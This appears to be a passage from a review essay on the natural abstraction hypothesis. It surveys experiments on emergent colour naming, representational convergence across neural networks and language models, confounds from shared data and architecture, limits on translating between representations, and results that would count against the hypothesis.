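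### Efficient systems that no language uses

Efficiency is much easier to achieve than resemblance to human languages. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial systems by choosing three to ten colour chips at random as prototypes and naming every other colour mostly after the nearest one. These systems tended to be more efficient than human languages, but 38% of them were clearly unlike any language in the survey. The closeness of the agents' codes to the curve is therefore only weak evidence that their categories are human ones. Chaabouni and colleagues also reported that the boundaries in their agents' codes partly differed from those in human languages.

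Carlsson and colleagues found that adding new learners brought the codes closer to human languages. In each of up to 250 generations, a new speaker learned from 300 colour-name pairs produced by the previous speaker. It then played a signalling game with a new listener, which changed the code further, before producing names for the next speaker to learn.

Starting this process from the 302 efficient systems that were unlike any human language reduced their average dissimilarity to the closest language from 0.38 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 means identical. The systems also became slightly more efficient. With three colour words, the theoretical optimum differs from the human systems, and most of the evolved systems resembled the human ones rather than the optimum.

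Combining communication with new learners kept the codes within the human range of complexity, even when the agents had 100 words available. Learning without communication made the codes too simple, and about 6% ended up with a single word for all colours. When agents communicated but there were no new learners, many codes became more complex than any human language in the survey.

These results support human-compatibility because nothing in the process referred to human colour words, but both experiments built in human colour perception. Chaabouni and colleagues and Carlsson and colleagues both described each chip to the speaker by its coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances match how different colours look to people. Carlsson and colleagues also based the listener's reward on those distances. The experiments therefore show that agents given human colour perception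 tend to arrive at human-like colour words, but they didn't test whether agents with different colour perception would do the same.

### Language models as learners

In *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) ran a similar process with language models. They first asked 39 models to name the 330 chips in English. Larger models trained to follow instructions did best, but many did badly. Two models produced naming systems that looked more like those of small languages in the survey than like English. This hints that the models have some human-like categories they didn't simply copy from English.

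They then gave four of the better models made-up words assigned to the chips at random. A model saw a sample of chips with their names and had to name all 330. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next generation. The prompts described the chips by numerical features and did not mention colour. After about four generations, the naming systems were close to the efficiency curve and more like those of human languages than at the start. Only Gemini 2.0 produced the full human range of complexity, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen drifted towards simpler systems.

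In theory, a chain like this ends up reflecting the learners' own biases, whatever the starting names. Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models share a human bias towards efficient categories, but say they don't know its source. One obvious source is human text. The made-up words stopped the models from relying on colour names they knew, but a model may still recognise three numbers as a colour code, which is common on the web. Another of their tests, using circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them, supports this suspicion. Gemini had trouble when it received the circles as pairs of numbers. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that this is because such numbers, unlike colour codes, rarely appear online with any visual meaning. When they showed Gemini pictures of the circles, it did develop compact categories.

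Signalling games between language models have the same limitation. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) points out that these agents attach new signals to an already structured space of meanings. In that experiment, channel capacity alone did not predict whether the agents coordinated.

### Photographs and populations

Recent experiments with photographs use more varied scenes and larger groups of agents. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations in which every agent both speaks and listens, and listeners also learn to imitate speakers. In one game, ten agents had to pick out one celebrity's face from ten. They succeeded 97% of the time, and two agents describing the same scene used the same symbol 83% of the time. In populations where half the agents only spoke and half only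 listened, the speakers agreed only 14% of the time, but the success rate was still 89% because the listeners had learned a separate code for each speaker.

Even within one population, then, agents can solve the same task with different vocabularies unless something pushes them to agree. Toquebiau and colleagues also found, in a colour game, that newcomers learn a code faster when the population shares it more uniformly. A newcomer needed about 10,000 interactions to learn the least uniform codes and fewer than 5,000 to learn the most uniform.

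The face symbols stood for bundles of attributes that tend to occur together. One went with smiling, young, blond faces, and another with grey-haired men who were not young. Many human concepts are also bundles, although Toquebiau and colleagues contrast the symbols' bundles with single concepts. "Old man" would be a fair translation of the second symbol. From the theory of natural latents, one would also expect a latent that explains why several attributes occur together. However, the comparison used only attributes that people had labelled, so a symbol that also depended on lighting or background would seem closer to a human concept than it was.

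Levy and colleagues tried to translate agents' codes into English. Their agents played games in which they sent six-symbol messages about photographs of everyday scenes. The researchers then trained a translation system on these messages and a separate collection of English captions, without indicating which message went with which caption. They compared the system's translations with captions people had written for the same images, using BLEU, which scores overlap in words and phrases from 0 to 100.

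The best scores, averaging 9.2, came from a game where each distractor belonged to a different category. When the distractors came from the same broad group as the target, such as a cow when the target was a giraffe, the average was only 6.1. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, so the trained agents' messages contained something the system could connect to English. The translations often got the main object right but missed details or invented them. On a separate measure of how well a text fits its image, the best translations scored 0.19, compared with 0.15 for the untrained agents and 0.29 for real captions.

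Results across training runs are less favorable to convergence. Within the same type of game, how well an image's messages translated in one run had almost no correlation with how well they translated in another. Levy and colleagues take this to mean that each run produces its own language. Their test compares translation quality, not the categories themselves, so two codes could still group images similarly. But if every code described the same obvious objects, some images would probably be easy to translate in every run.

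### What pushes codes towards human categories

In these experiments, codes become more human-like when agents are under pressure to drop detail. A narrow or noisy channel makes fine distinctions hard to transmit. New learners see only some examples and have to guess the rest, so arbitrary exceptions tend to disappear. Varied tasks prevent agents from fitting their words to one purpose.

*Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how the best choice of words depends on the task. In its example, a passenger has only two words for telling an inattentive driver the angle of the steering wheel. If the only goal is to drive straight, the best words mean "straight" and "veering". If the driver needs to estimate the angle as accurately as possible for any purpose, the best words divide the circle in half,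 perhaps into left and right. In the paper's experiments, rewarding this general informativeness helped agents learn faster and cope better with unfamiliar material, while limiting complexity brought their codes closer to human languages.

None of these pressures depends on human categories, and any creature that communicates would face some version of them, which fits the hypothesis well. But the pressures would produce compact categories even in a world without natural boundaries. On a perfectly even circle of hues, four efficient words would each cover a quarter of the circle, and it wouldn't matter where the first boundary went. Two populations could then have equally good codes with completely different boundaries.

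Real colour space is uneven, and this seems to affect where the boundaries go. When Imel and Zaslavsky shifted all of Gemini's final categories around the hue circle, the systems became less efficient and less like human languages. The results for the other three models were less clear. So the pressures largely determine how many categories there are, and the shape of the space helps determine where they lie. For colour, that shape depends heavily on human eyes, so a bee, which sees ultraviolet light, would have a different space.

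An experimenter could separate the influence of the world's structure from that of the pressures on the agents by removing the structure and keeping the pressures. The experimenter would take objects whose features tend to occur together and shuffle each feature among the objects, so that it stayed just as common but no longer tended to occur with the others. If unconnected populations agreed on their categories much better before the shuffling than after it, the structure of the world would explain the difference. If they agreed equally well in both cases, the pressures or the design of the agents would be the better explanation.

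The agents' vision is a further problem in experiments that use photographs. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) notes that agents usually receive images through a fixed, pretrained network, so the results relate their language to that network's output rather than to perception they developed themselves. Levy and colleagues' speaker and listener shared a network first trained to sort photographs into human categories, which the researchers acknowledge may limit how far their findings generalise. Toquebiau and colleagues used DINOv2, which learned without labels, although people still took and selected the photographs.

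This confound weakens the positive results much more than the negative ones. If agents that process images with such a network develop a word for giraffes, the network may have separated giraffes from everything else before the game began. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents had the same advantage, yet they came to treat a cabin and a telephone as nearly the same thing.

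## Rival explanations and the results that would count against the hypothesis

Most of the learners in these experiments trained on photographs or text that people made and use one of a few network designs, and nearly all learned by gradient descent. Any of these similarities could make learners agree even if the world had no natural abstractions. To find out how much each one matters, an experimenter has to vary it while holding the others fixed.

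### Shared and human-made data

If two networks learned from the same pictures, their agreement may only reflect what is in those pictures. One control is to train copies of a network on different data. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which made CKA a standard measure, reports that networks trained on different image datasets had similar early layers but not similar later ones. Early layers respond mainly to edges and patches of colour, which appear in any photograph, while later layers represent concepts like dogs and chairs. The difference in later layers seems to count against convergence, but the networks probably had different tasks as well as different data, because giving a classifier new photographs usually also gives it new categories.

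*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes experiments that separate data from tasks. The researchers could vary how many training examples two models shared, or keep the examples and relabel them so that the models had to learn different tasks. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, cite this work for the finding that overlap in either data or tasks makes models more alike. Edamadaka and colleagues' materials models fit the same pattern, since sharing data made them more alike than sharing a design did.

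Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, giving 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 models. They reduced each model's similarities between photographs to 50 dimensions, then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The most universal dimension scored 0.54, about 64% of what repeat runs on a single model typically achieved. Differences in training data, design, training objective, size or performance did not explain which dimensions were universal.

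The shared dimensions were also easier for people to recognise. Raters looked at the photographs that scored highest on each dimension and said what they had in common. They found no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mostly grouped objects by kind. Models with more universal dimensions also predicted monkeys' brain activity and people's similarity judgements better. This is some of the best evidence that networks converge on human concepts in particular.

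But on average, the dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to its similarities as the universal ones did. If most minds learn subsets of a common pool, it is odd that so much of each model's structure is neither shared nor recognisable. Some of that structure may come from the method, which forces every model into exactly 50 dimensions.

The study also varied only which photographs the models saw. People took nearly all of them, of things that interested them, with cameras that record the light human eyes can see. A larger collection of such photographs would have the same bias. A better control would use recordings that nobody framed, such as footage from cameras on drifting buoys or wild animals. AlphaZero's games against itself and the models of molecules come closest to this so far, although people invented chess and chose which molecules to record.

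A commenter in this debate offered an informal result against the pure shared-data explanation. A network trained on which passages occur near each other learned concepts that carried over to unseen novels, but only when there was too much text to memorise. Shuffling the order of the text removed about 95% of the effect, so the network had learned something about how events follow one another, not just which words are common. But the order could still reflect how people tell stories, since people wrote the novels.

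### Architecture and training

Networks with similar architectures might have similar representations even before training, so one control is to compare untrained networks. Usama and Chang did this with language models and found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture.

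The result shows that a high raw CKA is no sign of learning, but it doesn't show how much of the trained models' agreement is due to architecture. The study used only 800 problems, and by Shi and colleagues' formula for chance agreement, pure noise with 4,000 dimensions would score about 0.83 on that many inputs. An untrained network may also group inputs by the words they share, and training may replace this grouping with one that happens to score lower. In Mahner and colleagues' study, which corrected for chance, untrained networks scored close to zero.

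Usama and Chang also found that the models were more alike on problems most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), though the reverse held in mathematics. Similarity averaged 0.875 in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. The models seem to be more alike in how they encode a question than in how they answer it. This is compatible with shared concepts, but similarity on problems the models get wrong can't be evidence that they have understood the world in the same way.

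Researchers who compared trained networks of different designs disagree about how much design matters.

- *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) names it as the main predictor of similarity between vision models. Transformers formed one tight cluster and convolutional networks a looser one, even on unfamiliar images. The transformer cluster included models trained on labels, on captions and on neither, so a shared objective can't explain it.

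- *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* reports that three models that read text from left to right were more alike, by CKA, than any of them was to a model that reads in both directions. Nearest neighbours did not show this divide.

- *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that architecture had little influence compared with the task. Networks trained on one visual task were more similar to untrained networks than to networks trained on another task.

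- *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) also found that the training objective mattered more than design or size, though for a slightly different question. It measured whether two models that are similar on one set of images remain similar on another.

The choice of measure probably accounts for some of the conflict. CKA depends on how heavily a network weights each dimension, while Mahner and colleagues looked for individual dimensions that recur. Training every network design on every dataset under every objective, and correcting all the scores for chance, would resolve more of it. Including brains in the comparison is also useful because they share neither the networks' training method nor their hardware.

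### A bias towards simple functions

Huh and colleagues expect networks to converge partly because networks tend to learn simple solutions. The same tendency suggests a rival explanation, that networks might agree because they learn the same shortcut. For example, if a photograph's background is easier to detect than the animal in front of it, many networks might rely on snow to tell wolves from dogs.

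An experimenter could separate the two explanations by building a world where they predict different results. One feature would be easy to compute but appear in only one part of the data, and another would be hard to compute but recoverable from every part. Both would be equally useful for the task. If networks consistently shared the easy feature but not the hard one, simplicity would be the better explanation.

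None of these studies ran that test, but *What shapes feature representations?* came fairly close. It varied whether an easy feature of the input predicted the right answer. When the easy feature was predictive, separately trained networks resembled each other much more than when they had to rely on a harder feature. They also stayed closer to untrained networks. Since the experimenters chose which feature was predictive, the extra agreement came from how easy the feature was to compute, not from any special role it had in the world.

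Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that simplicity is part of their own explanation, because every mind has limited time and memory. But that reply covers only preferences that all minds share, not those peculiar to neural networks trained by gradient descent. For example, a three-line program can check whether a long row of bits contains an odd number of ones, but it is very hard to train a neural network to do this. A fair comparison would therefore include learners for which different things are simple, such as decision trees or programs found by search.

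### Limits on translation

Whether two systems agree also depends on how much effort is allowed for translating between them. A translation may exist that nobody could ever compute, and a powerful enough translator can make two systems appear to agree when they don't.

In *Natural Abstractions*, Lang, Jenner and Chan illustrate the first problem with a one-way permutation f. Suppose Alice identifies each object by a 128-bit number x and Bob stores f(x). Bob's code determines Alice's exactly, so the translation theorem is satisfied with no error. Computing f(x) from x is easy, but recovering x from f(x) could take up to 2¹²⁸ guesses (about 3 × 10³⁸), so in practice Bob's code would be no help to Alice. Lang, Jenner and Chan point out that when people say two minds share a concept, they mean that translating it is reasonably easy, which information theory alone can't express. Wentworth agreed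 and said the representation of abstractions had become his main concern.

The example is less worrying for small concepts. If Bob's code for a concept has only a thousand possible values, Alice can record in a table which of her values occurs with each of his. Encryption can hide even a single yes-or-no answer inside a long message, but a trained network is unlikely to do this with a concept it uses, because the rest of the network has to decode it. Still, failure to find a translation doesn't prove that the information is missing. The failure is bad for alignment even if a translation exists, because people can't use a translation they can't compute.

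Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the opposite problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, which studies a common test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, and train a reversible map that rearranges the network's activations so that certain coordinates are supposed to hold that variable.

2. Run the network on two inputs. Replace those coordinates in the first run with the ones from the second, and undo the map.

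3. Let the network finish, and check whether its output changes as the algorithm says it should.

One task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the answer is Anna. The algorithm's variable records the order in which the two names appear. With a flexible nonlinear map, language models with random weights passed the test 100% of the time, although they could not do the task. On a simpler task, deciding whether pairs of inputs are equal, small random networks passed more than 80% of the time.

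They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for it. The main assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently powerful map can then identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable, and set the activations to produce the required output. A perfect map can therefore exist even if the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

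Applying the same assumption to a whole network makes part of the translation theorem trivial. If the activations determine the input, then every concept computable from the input is a function of the activations, so the existence of such a function is almost no evidence about what the network has learned.

The obvious remedy is to limit which maps are allowed. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, linear maps did well mainly on networks that had learned the task, though they sometimes scored higher than the network itself. But a limit that is too strict will miss real structure, as with Goodfire's car, whose position lay along a curve. Even the choice among simple maps affects the result. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) found that similarity between layers rose when the map could rescale as well as rotate, and rose again when it could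 be any linear map with a shift.

Testing on unfamiliar inputs helps more than any particular limit on the map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. A convincing test would therefore fix the type of map in advance, use a new kind of input for the final check, and apply the same procedure to untrained networks. Only agreement beyond what the untrained networks achieve would count as evidence.

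Researchers also need to fix the measure of agreement in advance. After agreement on nearest neighbours had faded in large collections, *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) proposed that models share the directions between samples rather than which samples are close together. It reported convergence by that measure, which may well be a better one. But if each failure leads to a new definition of agreement, some definition will eventually succeed, particularly since larger models offer more room for chance correlations, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* warns. A new measure is justified if it predicts results on models and data that nobody used to choose it.

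### What defenders would accept as a counterexample

Even if a test with all these controls found two systems with different abstractions, the result might not refute the hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 LessWrong post, argues that defenders can explain away nearly any such case.

A system with a black-and-white camera will have no concept of blue, and an isolated islander might have no concept of a laptop, but neither case would count against the hypothesis. In a thought experiment, an agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid of black and white squares and can flip the colour of the square it is on. If it earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and has little memory, it will probably think in terms of a top and a bottom half. With plenty of memory, it could store the right colour for each of the 36 squares. An agent that earns points for a black centre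 and a white rim would have different categories.

Defenders could attribute each of these differences to senses, surroundings, resources or goals. But if minds have to match in all four respects before the hypothesis applies to them, it amounts to little more than the claim that identical minds have identical concepts. The author suspects that when minds do agree, it is almost entirely because they are similar.

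The first reply rules out most of these excuses. The two systems do need to be in roughly the same environment. Different senses make convergence harder, but more capable minds overcome this, as people did when they developed concepts of infrared light and radio waves. Another commenter mentions deaf-blind people who follow speech by touching the speaker's face. Different goals and resources do not excuse a failure to converge, provided that the goals call for general-purpose abilities and the systems actually have them. The first reply calls such a failure "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis.

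This is a real commitment, but the condition about general abilities is a loophole, because anyone can say that a system with strange concepts is too narrow to count. A defender could dismiss KataGo's mistakes about ring-shaped groups, for example, because the program can only play Go. To close the loophole, researchers would have to measure general ability first, on tasks that don't involve the disputed concept.

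Another reason the grid game is a poor counterexample is that every new grid is random. The colour of one square doesn't help predict the colour of any other, so the starting grids contain no natural latent. As one commenter pointed out, the halves and the rim exist only in the agents' goals. The commenter added that if both agents played on the same grid, each would need the other's categories to predict the other's behaviour. Someone could easily test this by training two such agents.

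The author was still frustrated that people agreed that many systems don't converge but didn't treat this as evidence against the hypothesis. When asked what would be strong evidence against it, one commenter said a lack of convergence between AI systems when researchers describe their representations in terms of natural latents. The commenter also thought the hypothesis holds only under certain assumptions, and that the question is how restrictive they are. The proposed test is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured natural latents inside trained networks well enough to apply it.

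In a later exchange under the post, the defender says that a mind can avoid natural abstractions by reasoning at a lower level, which is correct but takes an enormous amount of computation, or by using bad abstractions, which gives wrong predictions. Reasoning that is correct and takes little computation has to use the natural ones. More precisely, then, a counterexample would be a summary that is as small and predicts as well as the supposedly natural concept, but from which one can't recover that concept. The translation theorem rules this out wherever a good natural latent exists, so one would have to look at systems where every candidate latent has large errors. Many everyday concepts may belong to such systems.

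According to the first reply, even narrow agents should also use a discrete set of abstractions rather than a continuum. Researchers could test this with the gear by training many agents on tasks that depend on its speed ω and temperature T, with rewards that shift gradually from one to the other across the population. They could then use interventions to find which quantities each agent stores before it combines them to make a decision. The hypothesis predicts clusters at ω and at T, even among agents whose rewards depend on both. The prediction fails if agents instead store a mixture aω + bT whose weights change smoothly with the rewards.

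### Whether the observer chooses the abstractions

A more philosophical objection, which critics raised again in 2026, is that summaries of a system are chosen by observers, not fixed by the world. The critics applied it to the hypothesis's best example, the gas. To define the entropy of a gas, Boltzmann counted the microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. But positions and velocities are continuous, so there are infinitely many arrangements, and a physicist has to divide the possibilities into small cells before counting. Classical physics doesn't fix the size of those cells. One could also group the arrangements by the position of one chosen molecule instead of by pressure, and get a completely different set of summaries.

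The size of the cells doesn't matter much. A gas of N molecules has 6N coordinates, so halving the cell width multiplies every count by 2⁶ᴺ. This raises every entropy by the same amount and doesn't change the differences between them, which we use to predict how the gas will behave.

Grouping by the position of one molecule is a better objection, but chaos again answers it. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* describes how collisions make later and later digits of the molecules' starting positions matter. If each collision makes any error ten times larger, an observer who knows the positions to 10 digits loses track after about 10 collisions, and one who knows 20 digits loses track after about 20. Molecules in air collide billions of times a second, so both lose track within a few nanoseconds. Wentworth has made a similar point in reply to this kind of objection.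 Even someone who cares only about one molecule can't predict its later position any better than pressure, temperature and volume allow.

He also conceded in that discussion that an observer's senses limit what it can distinguish, so its natural abstractions depend partly on them. He expects this to matter less as minds become more capable, because a mind with general abilities can learn the abstractions it lacks. One could test this by training networks of several sizes on the same scenes through very different sensors, such as cameras, radar and microphones, and checking whether larger networks agree more. Comparisons between vision and language models are a rough version of this test, and researchers still dispute whether agreement between them grows with size.

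The critics have a stronger case outside gases. Chaos quickly erases nearly all information about a gas's molecules, but the titles, colours, heights and weights of the books on a shelf last for years. When so many details persist, the full summary may be too large for any mind to keep, and the mind's purposes will then determine which parts it keeps. The hypothesis can allow for this if minds choose those parts from a common list. The physics of gases can't settle whether such a list exists, which is the question of discreteness again.

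### Results that would count against each part

The table lists a result of each kind for the main parts of the hypothesis. In a real test, the experimenter would also have to define words like "capable" and "small" numerically beforehand.

| Part of the hypothesis | Would count against it | Would not count against it | Has anyone looked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | In realistic simulations, the summary needed to predict distant regions grows in proportion to the region it describes | Neighbouring regions share a lot of detail | Yes, in Wentworth's linear network, where the summary stayed small. His attempt on the Game of Life did not work |
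| Human-compatibility | People can't learn the concepts of capable systems that trained without human data, even from many examples | A text-only model represents colours or smells differently from people | Partly. Grandmasters solved more of AlphaZero's puzzles after studying its solutions, but the study had no control group |
| Convergence | Generally capable learners with different goals keep different information about the same environment, and can't learn each other's concepts | A learner has no concept of something it never encountered, or two networks have a low CKA score | Partly. Mahner and colleagues compared many designs, datasets and objectives, but all on vision models |
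| Discreteness | As agents' rewards shift gradually from speed to temperature, the quantity they store slides from one to the other | Agents store both quantities, or versions of a concept differ slightly | Partly. Many autoencoder features recur in nearly every run, but unstable ones often share only a subspace |
| General-purpose minds can learn all natural abstractions | A generally capable system still lacks a concept after long and varied exposure | A narrow system or a very small mind never learns it | Partly. KataGo stayed vulnerable after nine rounds of extra training, but it only plays Go |
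| Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | In a world with a known natural latent, networks share other variables more consistently than the latent | A network trained on orbits does not recover a planet's mass | Apparently not in a world built for the purpose |
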